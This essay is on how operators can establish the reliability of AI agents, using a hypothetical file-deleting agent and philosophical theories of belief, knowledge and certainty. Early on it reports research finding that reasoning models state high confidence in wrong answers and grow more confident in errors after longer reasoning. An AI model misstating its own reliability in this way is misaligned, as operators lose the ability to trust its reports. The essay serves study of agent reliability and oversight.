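METR's results give some idea of how far common measures are from these targets. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and reports the lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. The 80% length is considerably shorter. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks and 80% of the time on two-hour tasks. If success follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve METR fits to its results, the agent would reach 99% on tasks of about three minutes and 99.9% on tasks of about 12 seconds. These last two figures are extrapolations and less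 reliable than measurements, because the far end of the curve depends on very few failures. But they show why a 50% success rate on long tasks is weak evidence that an agent can safely work alone.

### An agent's own confidence

Operators could do much less testing if an agent could predict its own failures. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to state their confidence as a number. The models, released between December 2024 and February 2025, were usually overconfident and often gave figures above 85% for wrong answers. They looked well calibrated on easy questions largely because nearly all their answers there were right.

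In the two models where the researchers could vary the length of reasoning, longer reasoning raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions and brought confidence closer to the success rate. But on obscure factual questions, it barely improved accuracy and made the models more confident in their wrong answers.

Mei and colleagues also had models start a new session and look for flaws in their earlier reasoning. Asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra, one model answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the right answer was 1969. Its confidence fell to 20% after it looked for flaws. This review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so operators can't assume it will help.

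Rabanser and colleagues found noticeably better calibration in recent models. The models' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures generally improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA.

An operator deciding whether to accept a particular result most needs the agent's reported confidence to distinguish successes from failures. Suppose an agent fails one run in 100 and reports high confidence on 90% of its successful runs. If it also reports high confidence on 80% of its failures, a confident report lowers the chance of failure only from 1% to about 0.9%. If it does so on just 10% of its failures, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The operator therefore has to test the agent to learn whether its confident reports are strong evidence or almost worthless.

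She still needs many trials if she relies on the agent's stated confidence. To confirm that the agent is right at least 999 times in 1,000 when it reports 99.9% confidence, she needs 2,995 such reports without a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues asked for confidence only after each task was finished, but the file-clearer would have to report its confidence before deleting anything. The accuracy of those earlier reports would need a separate test.

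### Lower targets and combined evidence

An estimate of one failure in a billion hours needs support whether it comes from tests or from a proof. Neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, writing in 1993, concluded from the limits of testing that only proof will do. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't show whether formal verification works better than several versions with a vote at such low failure rates, so people have to choose on other grounds. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects evidence of how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are often wrong.

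Many uses don't need such a rate. When a person reviews an agent's work before it takes effect, an occasional mistake may be only a nuisance. Even in dangerous industries, designers can require less reliability from the software if they add separate safety systems. Supporting a claim at the British nuclear assessors' limit of about one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is difficult but possible for some systems. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can measure it, a team that only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

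Good design can also replace a great deal of testing. Suppose the file-clearer moves files to a holding folder, and a separate program restores any that someone still needs. After 2,995 clean runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that the agent wrongly removes files in fewer than one run in 1,000. After 299 restorations without a failure, she can be 95% confident that restoration fails less than once in 100 attempts. If restoration is no more likely to fail on the files the agent wrongly removes than on those in her tests, these two limits together mean that permanent losses occur in fewer than one run in 100,000. The 5% doubts about each limit add up to 10%, so she has at least 90% confidence in that figure after about 3,300 trials. Testing the agent alone would take about 230,000 clean runs for the same confidence.

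Evidence from design and analysis can add to what testing shows. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method for engineers who are already 95% confident, for instance because of a proof and careful reviews, that a system has no faults. After 1,000 clean runs, there is then at least a 96% chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean, even under the worst-case assumption about the remaining 5%. With the uniform prior, the chance would be only about 9%, and nearly all of the difference comes from the engineers' prior confidence.

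Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest building up support in stages. An aircraft type may need to avoid catastrophic failure for a billion hours over its life, but for perhaps only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few aircraft are flying. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing could be enough for that year, and a first year without catastrophic failure would support the second. This approach assumes that the future resembles the past, which is doubtful for an agent whose operator replaces its model every few months.

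Different kinds of evidence add the most when they have different weaknesses. Suppose an agent has an even chance of being good, and good agents always pass both the tests and a code review. A bad agent has a 5% chance of passing the tests and a 10% chance of passing the review. An agent that passes the tests then has about a 95% chance of being good. If the review is independent of the tests, passing it as well raises this to about 99.5%. But if the reviewers, like the testers, never thought of junctions, and so approve half of the bad agents that passed the tests, the chance rises only to about 97.6%, which leaves about five times as much doubt.

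## What a belief must be like before an agent acts on it

Tests, reviews and proofs can all raise the support for a claim, but the file-clearing agent still has to either delete a file or leave it alone. Suppose deleting an unneeded file gains 1 point, deleting a needed file loses 1,000, and leaving the file alone scores 0. The agent's support for "This file is not needed" is 0.97. Some philosophers think the agent can decide from that number alone. Others think the agent may rely on the statement only if it believes it, knows it or is certain of it.

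### The credence a deletion needs

The expected utility of an action is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is. For the deletion it is

0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −29.03.

Leaving the file scores 0, so the agent should leave it. If p is the probability that the file isn't needed, deletion does better only if

p − 1,000(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1,000/1,001 ≈ 0.999.

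The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. A credence of 0.97 would be enough if the loss from a wrongful deletion were less than about 32 times the gain from a correct one. This might be true of a temporary file that a program can rebuild in a minute.

The agent may also be able to check first whether anyone needs the file. A check that is always right but takes 0.1 points off the score would bring the expected score to 0.97 − 0.1 = 0.87, because the agent would then delete the file only if nobody needed it. A weaker check can be worthless. If it misses one needed file in ten and never raises a false alarm, a clear result raises the probability that nobody needs the file to only about 0.9969, which is still below the threshold, so the agent would leave the file whatever the check found. If two such checks with independent errors both came back clear, the probability would rise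 to about 0.9997, and the agent could delete the file.

The agent can make this calculation without believing outright that the file isn't needed. Richard Jeffrey, whose rule allows learning without certainty, thought that degrees of belief were a better guide than the ordinary notion of belief. Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action* (2008), call this the standard picture, on which whether the person knows anything makes no difference to a decision. On this picture, a proof matters only through the credence it justifies. If its premises have support of 0.97 and the agent has no other evidence, the proof doesn't justify deleting the file, but a test log that raised the credence to 0.9995 would.

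But an agent can't keep every question open. If 20 yes-or-no questions about the disk bear on a plan, the agent has over a million combinations of answers to weigh. Treating 15 of the questions as settled leaves 32 combinations. Even the short calculation above relied on unquestioned assumptions, including that the scores were right and that the delete command would remove only this file. So an agent that uses expected utility still needs a way to decide what to treat as settled.

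### Belief as high credence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* distinguishes full belief, which has no degree, from credence, which comes in degrees. The simplest way to connect them is to say that it is rational to believe a statement exactly when it is rational to have a credence in it above some threshold. Richard Foley named this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. The threshold is usually close to 1 but below it, as in the version in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a collection edited by Igor Douven.

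With a threshold of 0.95, the agent believes the file isn't needed but still shouldn't delete it. Raising the threshold doesn't eliminate the problem. A threshold of 0.95 fails as a guide to action once a mistake would do more than 19 times as much harm as success would do good, and a threshold of 0.999 fails once the ratio passes 999. Belief in this sense is more useful for giving a plain answer, such as when an operator asks which files the agent considers unneeded.

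Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows that beliefs based on high probability are hard to combine. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Anyone who believes whatever has a probability above 0.99 will believe of each ticket that it will lose. If she can also combine her beliefs, she will believe that all the tickets will lose, although she knows that one will win. She has to give up the threshold, the rule that lets her combine beliefs, or the rule against contradictory beliefs. An agent faces the same problem if it knows that exactly one of 1,000 files is needed.

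In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author has checked and believes every statement in her book. She also knows that long books contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that this one surely does too. Each of her beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

In the lottery paradox, the combined claim "Every ticket will lose" is certainly false, whereas the combined claim in the preface paradox could be true. If an author makes 1,000 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.999, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. An agent that accepts each claim and then forgets its probability could treat a plan that relies on all 1,000 as safe, even though at least one of them is probably false. At 0.99 per claim, the chance that all are true falls below one half with only 69 claims.

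How much the chance of at least one error matters depends on the plan. Suppose the agent deletes 1,000 separate files, each with an independent 0.9995 probability of being unneeded. The chance of at least one wrongful deletion is about 39%, but the expected score is still positive, at about 500 points, because each file adds its own gain or loss. If the agent is instead moving a database in 1,000 steps and one wrong step ruins the whole move, the chance of success is the joint probability that every step is right.

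Kyburg and Foley both rejected the rule that someone entitled to believe each of several claims is entitled to believe their conjunction. This permits degrees of support but weakens proof, since someone can be entitled to believe every premise of a valid argument but not its conclusion. The loss is manageable in a short argument. If nine premises each have a probability of 0.999, then by Adams's bound the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.991, which is still above a threshold of 0.99.

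Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* presents merely statistical evidence as another challenge to the view. The agent's figure of 0.97 might come from the fact that 97% of the files on this disk are junk, or from an index entry of a kind that is right 97% of the time. Many people would say that only the index entry gives the agent a reason to believe something about this file, just as they would not want a court to find against one spectator because most of the crowd hadn't paid. The distinction seems to make little difference to a single deletion, because about three in every hundred files deleted on either basis would be needed. It matters more afterwards, because someone can trace and repair a wrong index entry.

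### Beliefs that survive new information

*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* identifies two serious drawbacks of the threshold view: an agent can believe two claims without believing their conjunction, and its beliefs can easily contradict each other. Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory avoids both by requiring more than a high credence. A claim is stable if learning anything consistent with it would leave its probability above a chosen level, which must be at least one half. The agent picks one stable claim and believes everything that follows from it.

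Take an agent that distinguishes four possibilities:

| Disk | File | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No junctions | Not needed | 0.49 |
| Junctions | Not needed | 0.48 |
| Junctions | Needed | 0.02 |
| No junctions | Needed | 0.01 |

The claim that the file isn't needed has a probability of 0.97. Short of contradicting the claim, the agent's evidence would lower this probability most by ruling out the first possibility. The probability would then be 0.48 / 0.51, or about 94%, so the claim is stable with the level set at one half. A quick test gives the same result. At that level, a claim with a probability below 1 is stable exactly when each possibility that makes it true is more probable than all the possibilities that make it false combined. Here the less probable of the two possibilities that make the claim true has a probability of 0.48, while those that make it false total 0.03.

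The agent can now combine its beliefs, because if two statements follow from the same stable claim, so does their conjunction. Its beliefs also can't contradict each other, since the stable claim is possible. The theory uses probabilities to determine which claim the agent may start from, and deduction to derive further beliefs from it, however many steps that takes.

In the lottery, "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.999, which is higher than 0.97, but it isn't stable. If the agent learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, the probability drops to 0.5. So an agent that considers all 1,000 tickets can't believe that any particular ticket will lose, and the paradox doesn't arise.

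But the result depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If it asks only whether ticket 1 will win, there are two possibilities, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999, and "Ticket 1 will lose" is stable. This is dangerous for an agent that knows exactly one of 1,000 files is needed but considers them one at a time. It could believe that the first isn't needed and delete it, then do the same with the next, and so on. The theory rules out these beliefs only if the agent considers all the files together.

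The theory can also leave an agent with very little to believe. If every combination of true and false among the 1,000 independent claims counts as a separate possibility, the strongest stable claim below certainty is that they aren't all false. "All of them are true" isn't stable, because its probability is 37%, against 63% for everything else. Allowing for up to one, two or 500 false claims doesn't help, because any single combination with that many errors is less probable than all the excluded combinations together. In response to the preface paradox, Leitgeb says the author should believe something weaker than the whole book, such as that the great majority of its statements are true. If she asks only whether more than five of her claims are false, she can believe that at most five are, with a probability of about 99.9%. An agent can use that belief if its plan would still work with five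 of the claims false.

Stability at a level of one half still doesn't justify the deletion. Leitgeb allows the level to vary with the context, so the agent could set it at 1,000/1,001. Each possibility that makes the claim true would then have to be more than 1,000 times as probable as all the possibilities that make it false combined, and 0.48 is only 16 times 0.03. The agent would no longer believe that the file isn't needed, so it wouldn't delete it. This is the right result, but the agent had to calculate the expected-utility threshold to choose that level.

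### Acting only on what one knows

In Hawthorne and Stanley's example, you hold a one-dollar ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000, and someone offers you a cent for it. You reason that you should sell, because you will lose and keeping the ticket will bring you nothing, while selling it will bring you a cent. This reasoning is absurd even though you will almost certainly lose. Hawthorne and Stanley say it is absurd because you don't know that you will lose.

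A defender of expected utility can explain the case without mentioning knowledge, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of $5,000 is worth 50 cents. Hawthorne and Stanley therefore also consider an offer of $5 for a ticket with an expected return of $2. Selling is now the right thing to do, but "I will lose" is still a bad reason for doing it. Similarly, a surgeon may be right to perform a risky operation but wrong to justify it by thinking that the patient won't die. Under their principle, if the best option depends on whether a statement is true, a person may treat the statement as a reason for acting exactly when she knows it.

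Conditional instructions give the principle some support. Hawthorne and Stanley imagine a master chef who tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. An assistant who takes it out without knowing whether it is done has made a mistake, even if the cake turns out perfect. The file-clearer is likewise told to delete a file if nobody needs it. If it deletes files on a hunch and is lucky for a month, its operator still has good reason to complain.

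People can know something without proof. For example, they know where a restaurant is because they have been there. They can also act on what they know about probabilities. Someone who knows that rain is fairly likely may take an umbrella on her walk for that reason, although she would have cancelled the walk if she had known that it would rain. The agent doesn't know that the file is not needed, so it can't use that as a reason. It can use the 97% probability that the file is not needed, which favours leaving the file or checking it, as before.

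The knowledge norm gives deduction a larger role than the threshold view does. Hawthorne and Stanley want to keep the principle that a person can come to know a conclusion by deducing it from any number of things she knows. They therefore assign probability 1 to whatever a person knows, so there are no small doubts to add up. If the engineer knows that each of the 5,000 index entries is accurate, she can know that all of them are.

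But if one entry is wrong, she knows at most 4,999 of them, and she can't tell which one to leave out. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that every theory has cases like this, because people can also be mistaken about what they are certain of. That is true of people, but less so of a program that stores its credences as numbers. The file-clearer can read its credence in an entry from memory, but it can't look up whether the entry is true.

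### The surgeon who checks again

Brown (2008) argues in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* that knowledge isn't always enough to act on. In one example, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. In the afternoon, with the patient asleep on the table, she reads the notes before operating. A student asks a nurse whether the surgeon doesn't know which kidney it is. The nurse replies that of course she knows, but asks the student to imagine what it would be like if she removed the wrong one.

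The case is difficult for Hawthorne and Stanley because they assign probability 1 to whatever an agent knows. If "It is the left kidney" has probability 1, checking the notes can't change the decision and only wastes time. If its probability is 0.9999, and removing the wrong kidney is a million times as bad as a minute's delay, the expected harm that checking prevents is about 100 times the harm of the delay.

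Suppose Liz knows that she was born in England. She would still be foolish to bet her home on it to win a pound. Hawthorne and Stanley discuss such bets and suggest that a person may lose knowledge when the stakes rise, so Liz could stop knowing where she was born when someone offers her the bet.

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a view on which this happens naturally. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* describes their argument, whatever a person knows is warranted enough to justify any action. So if a statement isn't warranted enough for some action she is considering, she doesn't know it. With the same evidence, the file-clearer might know that a file isn't needed when it is only moving the file to a holding folder, but not when it would be deleting the file permanently.

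Hawthorne and Stanley think this gets the explanation backwards. On their view, selling the lottery ticket for a cent seems irrational because the owner doesn't know it will lose. They also object that the approach could let someone know each of two things without knowing both. In their example, someone is 90% confident that each of two laws is in force and 80% confident that both are. Each law carries a £10 fine for a certain action. Suppose the action is worth £19.50 to her before any fines. Her expected fines are £18, so she should go ahead. Taking just one law for granted raises them to about £18.90, so she should still go ahead. But if she takes both for granted, they rise to £20, which is more than the action is worth. By Fantl and McGrath's test, she might therefore know that each law is in force without knowing that both are.

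Brown points out that high stakes can't explain what seems wrong with small bets at long odds. Liz would also be unwise to risk £3 to win a tiny fraction of a penny, although she can easily afford to lose £3. Hawthorne and Stanley accept this, and suggest that perhaps Liz is right to take the bet, and what seems wrong is the sort of person she would have to be, since someone who takes such bets whenever she thinks she knows will one day take one when she doesn't. Brown replies that if Liz could easily be wrong about such things, she probably doesn't know where she was born. If she could hardly ever be wrong, the habit will rarely cost her anything, and it is hard to see why it is a flaw.

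The reply is more convincing for the surgeon, who performs hundreds of operations and needs a rule for all of them. A hospital can require a check before each operation even if the surgeon nearly always knows the answer. But the rule makes sense because she might be wrong in any given operation, so it depends on the small probability of error that Hawthorne and Stanley removed.

Brown also argues that knowledge isn't always necessary for acting on a belief. A woman checks the timetable online and sees an express train at 12.20. A hacker has replaced the current timetable with last season's, but luckily both list a train at 12.20. Most philosophers would say she has a justified true belief but doesn't know. Yet it seems perfectly reasonable for her to plan around the train. Hawthorne and Stanley would call her mistake excusable. Brown replies with a case in which someone fails to act, so there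 is no action to excuse. A man finds "potatoes" on a shopping list and comes home without any. His children had written the list as a game, though the family really had run out. He can't defend himself by saying he didn't know they needed potatoes.

Brown concludes that the evidence a person needs before acting on a belief depends on the situation, and may be stronger or weaker than knowledge requires. She points out that two people can know the same thing, one on better evidence than the other, as when both have read a film's starting time in the paper but only one has phoned the cinema. Similarly, after one proof checker has accepted her proof, the engineer may know that her code meets its specification and still have good reason to run a second checker before the code goes into an aircraft.

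### Certain enough for the occasion

People sometimes expect more than knowledge before someone acts. Brown imagines a mother telling a teenager, "You weren't certain there'd be a bus home that late." Bob Beddor argued in 2020 that certainty is the general standard, so that someone may rely on a statement in deciding what to do if and only if her evidence makes it certain. On this view, the surgeon checks the notes because she knows which kidney it is but isn't certain.

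Requiring certainty before an agent acts on a belief would rule out nearly every belief if certainty meant that no error was conceivable. Defenders of such views therefore let the standard vary with the context. Roger Clarke argued in 2013 that believing something means having a credence of 1 in it, relative to a context that determines which possibilities the person takes seriously. Daniel Greco has defended a similar use of probability 1. On this approach, an agent can be certain that a file index is accurate while it decides which folder to visit first, and stop being certain when it is about to delete something.

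Within one context, an agent can combine any number of beliefs and still be certain of the result, because each belief has probability 1. On this view, a change of context explains the preface paradox. The author is certain of each statement while she writes it, but takes the possibility of mistakes seriously when she turns to the preface. A belief doesn't need a strict proof, but proof is the right way to reason from whatever the context treats as certain.

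The weak point for an artificial agent is carrying a belief from one context to another. Suppose the file-clearer makes a quick list of files that are probably junk to estimate how much space it could free. For that estimate, it can ignore the 3% chance that it is wrong about a file. But if it saves the list under the heading "Not needed", the list doesn't record that uncertainty. If a later step treats the heading as fact, the agent may delete a needed file, even though each step in its reasoning was reasonable in its own context.

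The agent also needs a rule for which possibilities to consider before each action. It can safely ignore a possibility if doing so wouldn't change which action comes out best. If losing the file subtracts only 10 points, the agent can ignore the 3% chance, because the expected score is 0.97 − 0.3 = 0.67 and deletion is still best. If losing it subtracts 1,000 points, ignoring that chance would lead the agent to the wrong choice. But the agent can't apply this test without probabilities and scores, so contextual certainty seems to save effort once somebody has done the expected-utility calculation, at least roughly.

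### Taking a statement for granted without believing it

Michael Bratman and L. J. Cohen separate believing something from accepting it for a purpose. In one of Bratman's examples, someone planning a building project has only a range of estimates for the cost. Running out of money halfway would be a disaster, so in his planning he takes for granted that the cost will be at the top of the range. He doesn't believe that it will, and he would use his real estimate if offered a bet on the final cost. For Cohen, accepting a statement means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial, whatever she privately believes.

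Belief responds to evidence and people can't simply choose it, while acceptance is partly a practical decision. Acceptance therefore naturally describes what engineers do when they write the premises of a proof. When the engineer proves her agent safe on the assumption that any program may start at any moment, she doesn't think one is likely to start in any given millisecond. She accepts the assumption because the proof then also covers the times when nothing starts. Cohen held that someone who accepts several statements is committed to accepting what follows from them, so acceptance, unlike high credence, can support long deductions.

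In the original case, the agent could accept "This file is needed" until a check shows otherwise, even though its credence in it is only 0.03. It would then leave the file alone without calculating anything. Designers can write such a rule into a program and inspect it, which is harder to do with a credence that a neural network produces.

An assumption that is cautious in one decision can be reckless in another. Assuming that every file is needed keeps an agent from deleting something important, but if the agent also assumed this when the disk was filling up, it would delete nothing, and the computer might stop working for lack of space. Somebody therefore has to decide which assumptions the agent should accept for which purpose, usually by weighing how probable each error is and how much harm it would do. Acceptance thus combines the two approaches, using degrees of support to choose the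 assumptions and proof to draw conclusions from them.

### Knowing a probability

Hawthorne and Stanley allow people to act on what they know about chances, but one objection is that this misdescribes what people are thinking about. A driver who takes the left fork because a restaurant is probably that way seems to be thinking about the restaurant, but on their account "probably" is about what her own knowledge makes likely. Animals and small children also seem to act on partial beliefs, perhaps without any concept of chance. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that the driver could always have used the underlying facts instead, such as that three of the five people she asked pointed left.

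Sarah Moss offers a different solution in her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). Philosophers usually treat the content of a belief as the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. Moss allows it to be a set of probability functions. If an agent has a 0.97 credence that the file isn't needed, the content of that credence is the set of functions that assign 0.97 to that statement. She argues that such a credence can itself be knowledge, in much the same way as a full belief can. The driver can know that the restaurant is probably on the left without thinking about her own evidence.

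On this view, a person should act on her credences only if they amount to knowledge, so the knowledge norm and expected utility no longer conflict. She may act on degrees of belief, but not on a number she has merely guessed. Moss's explanation of why statistics alone seem inadequate in court resembles Cohen's, but on her view the court can't know from the attendance figures even that the spectator probably didn't pay.

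The agent's credence must also be justified, which the calculation alone doesn't ensure. Suppose the agent reports a credence of 0.9995 that a file isn't needed. That is above the deletion threshold, and the agent expects to gain about half a point by deleting the file. If only 97% of the files it gives this credence are in fact unneeded, it loses an average of 29.03 points per deletion. Its arithmetic is correct, and its credences may obey every rule of probability, but it wasn't justified in holding a credence of 0.9995. The models that Mei and colleagues tested were usually overconfident, so this is a realistic worry.

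Moss doesn't give a formula for when a credence counts as knowledge, and ordinary disputes about knowledge would carry over to credences. A track record is the most obvious evidence, but an operator would need about 6,000 such reports without a mistake to support the 0.9995. Until she has them, she has better grounds for the 0.97, and the agent should leave the file where it is.
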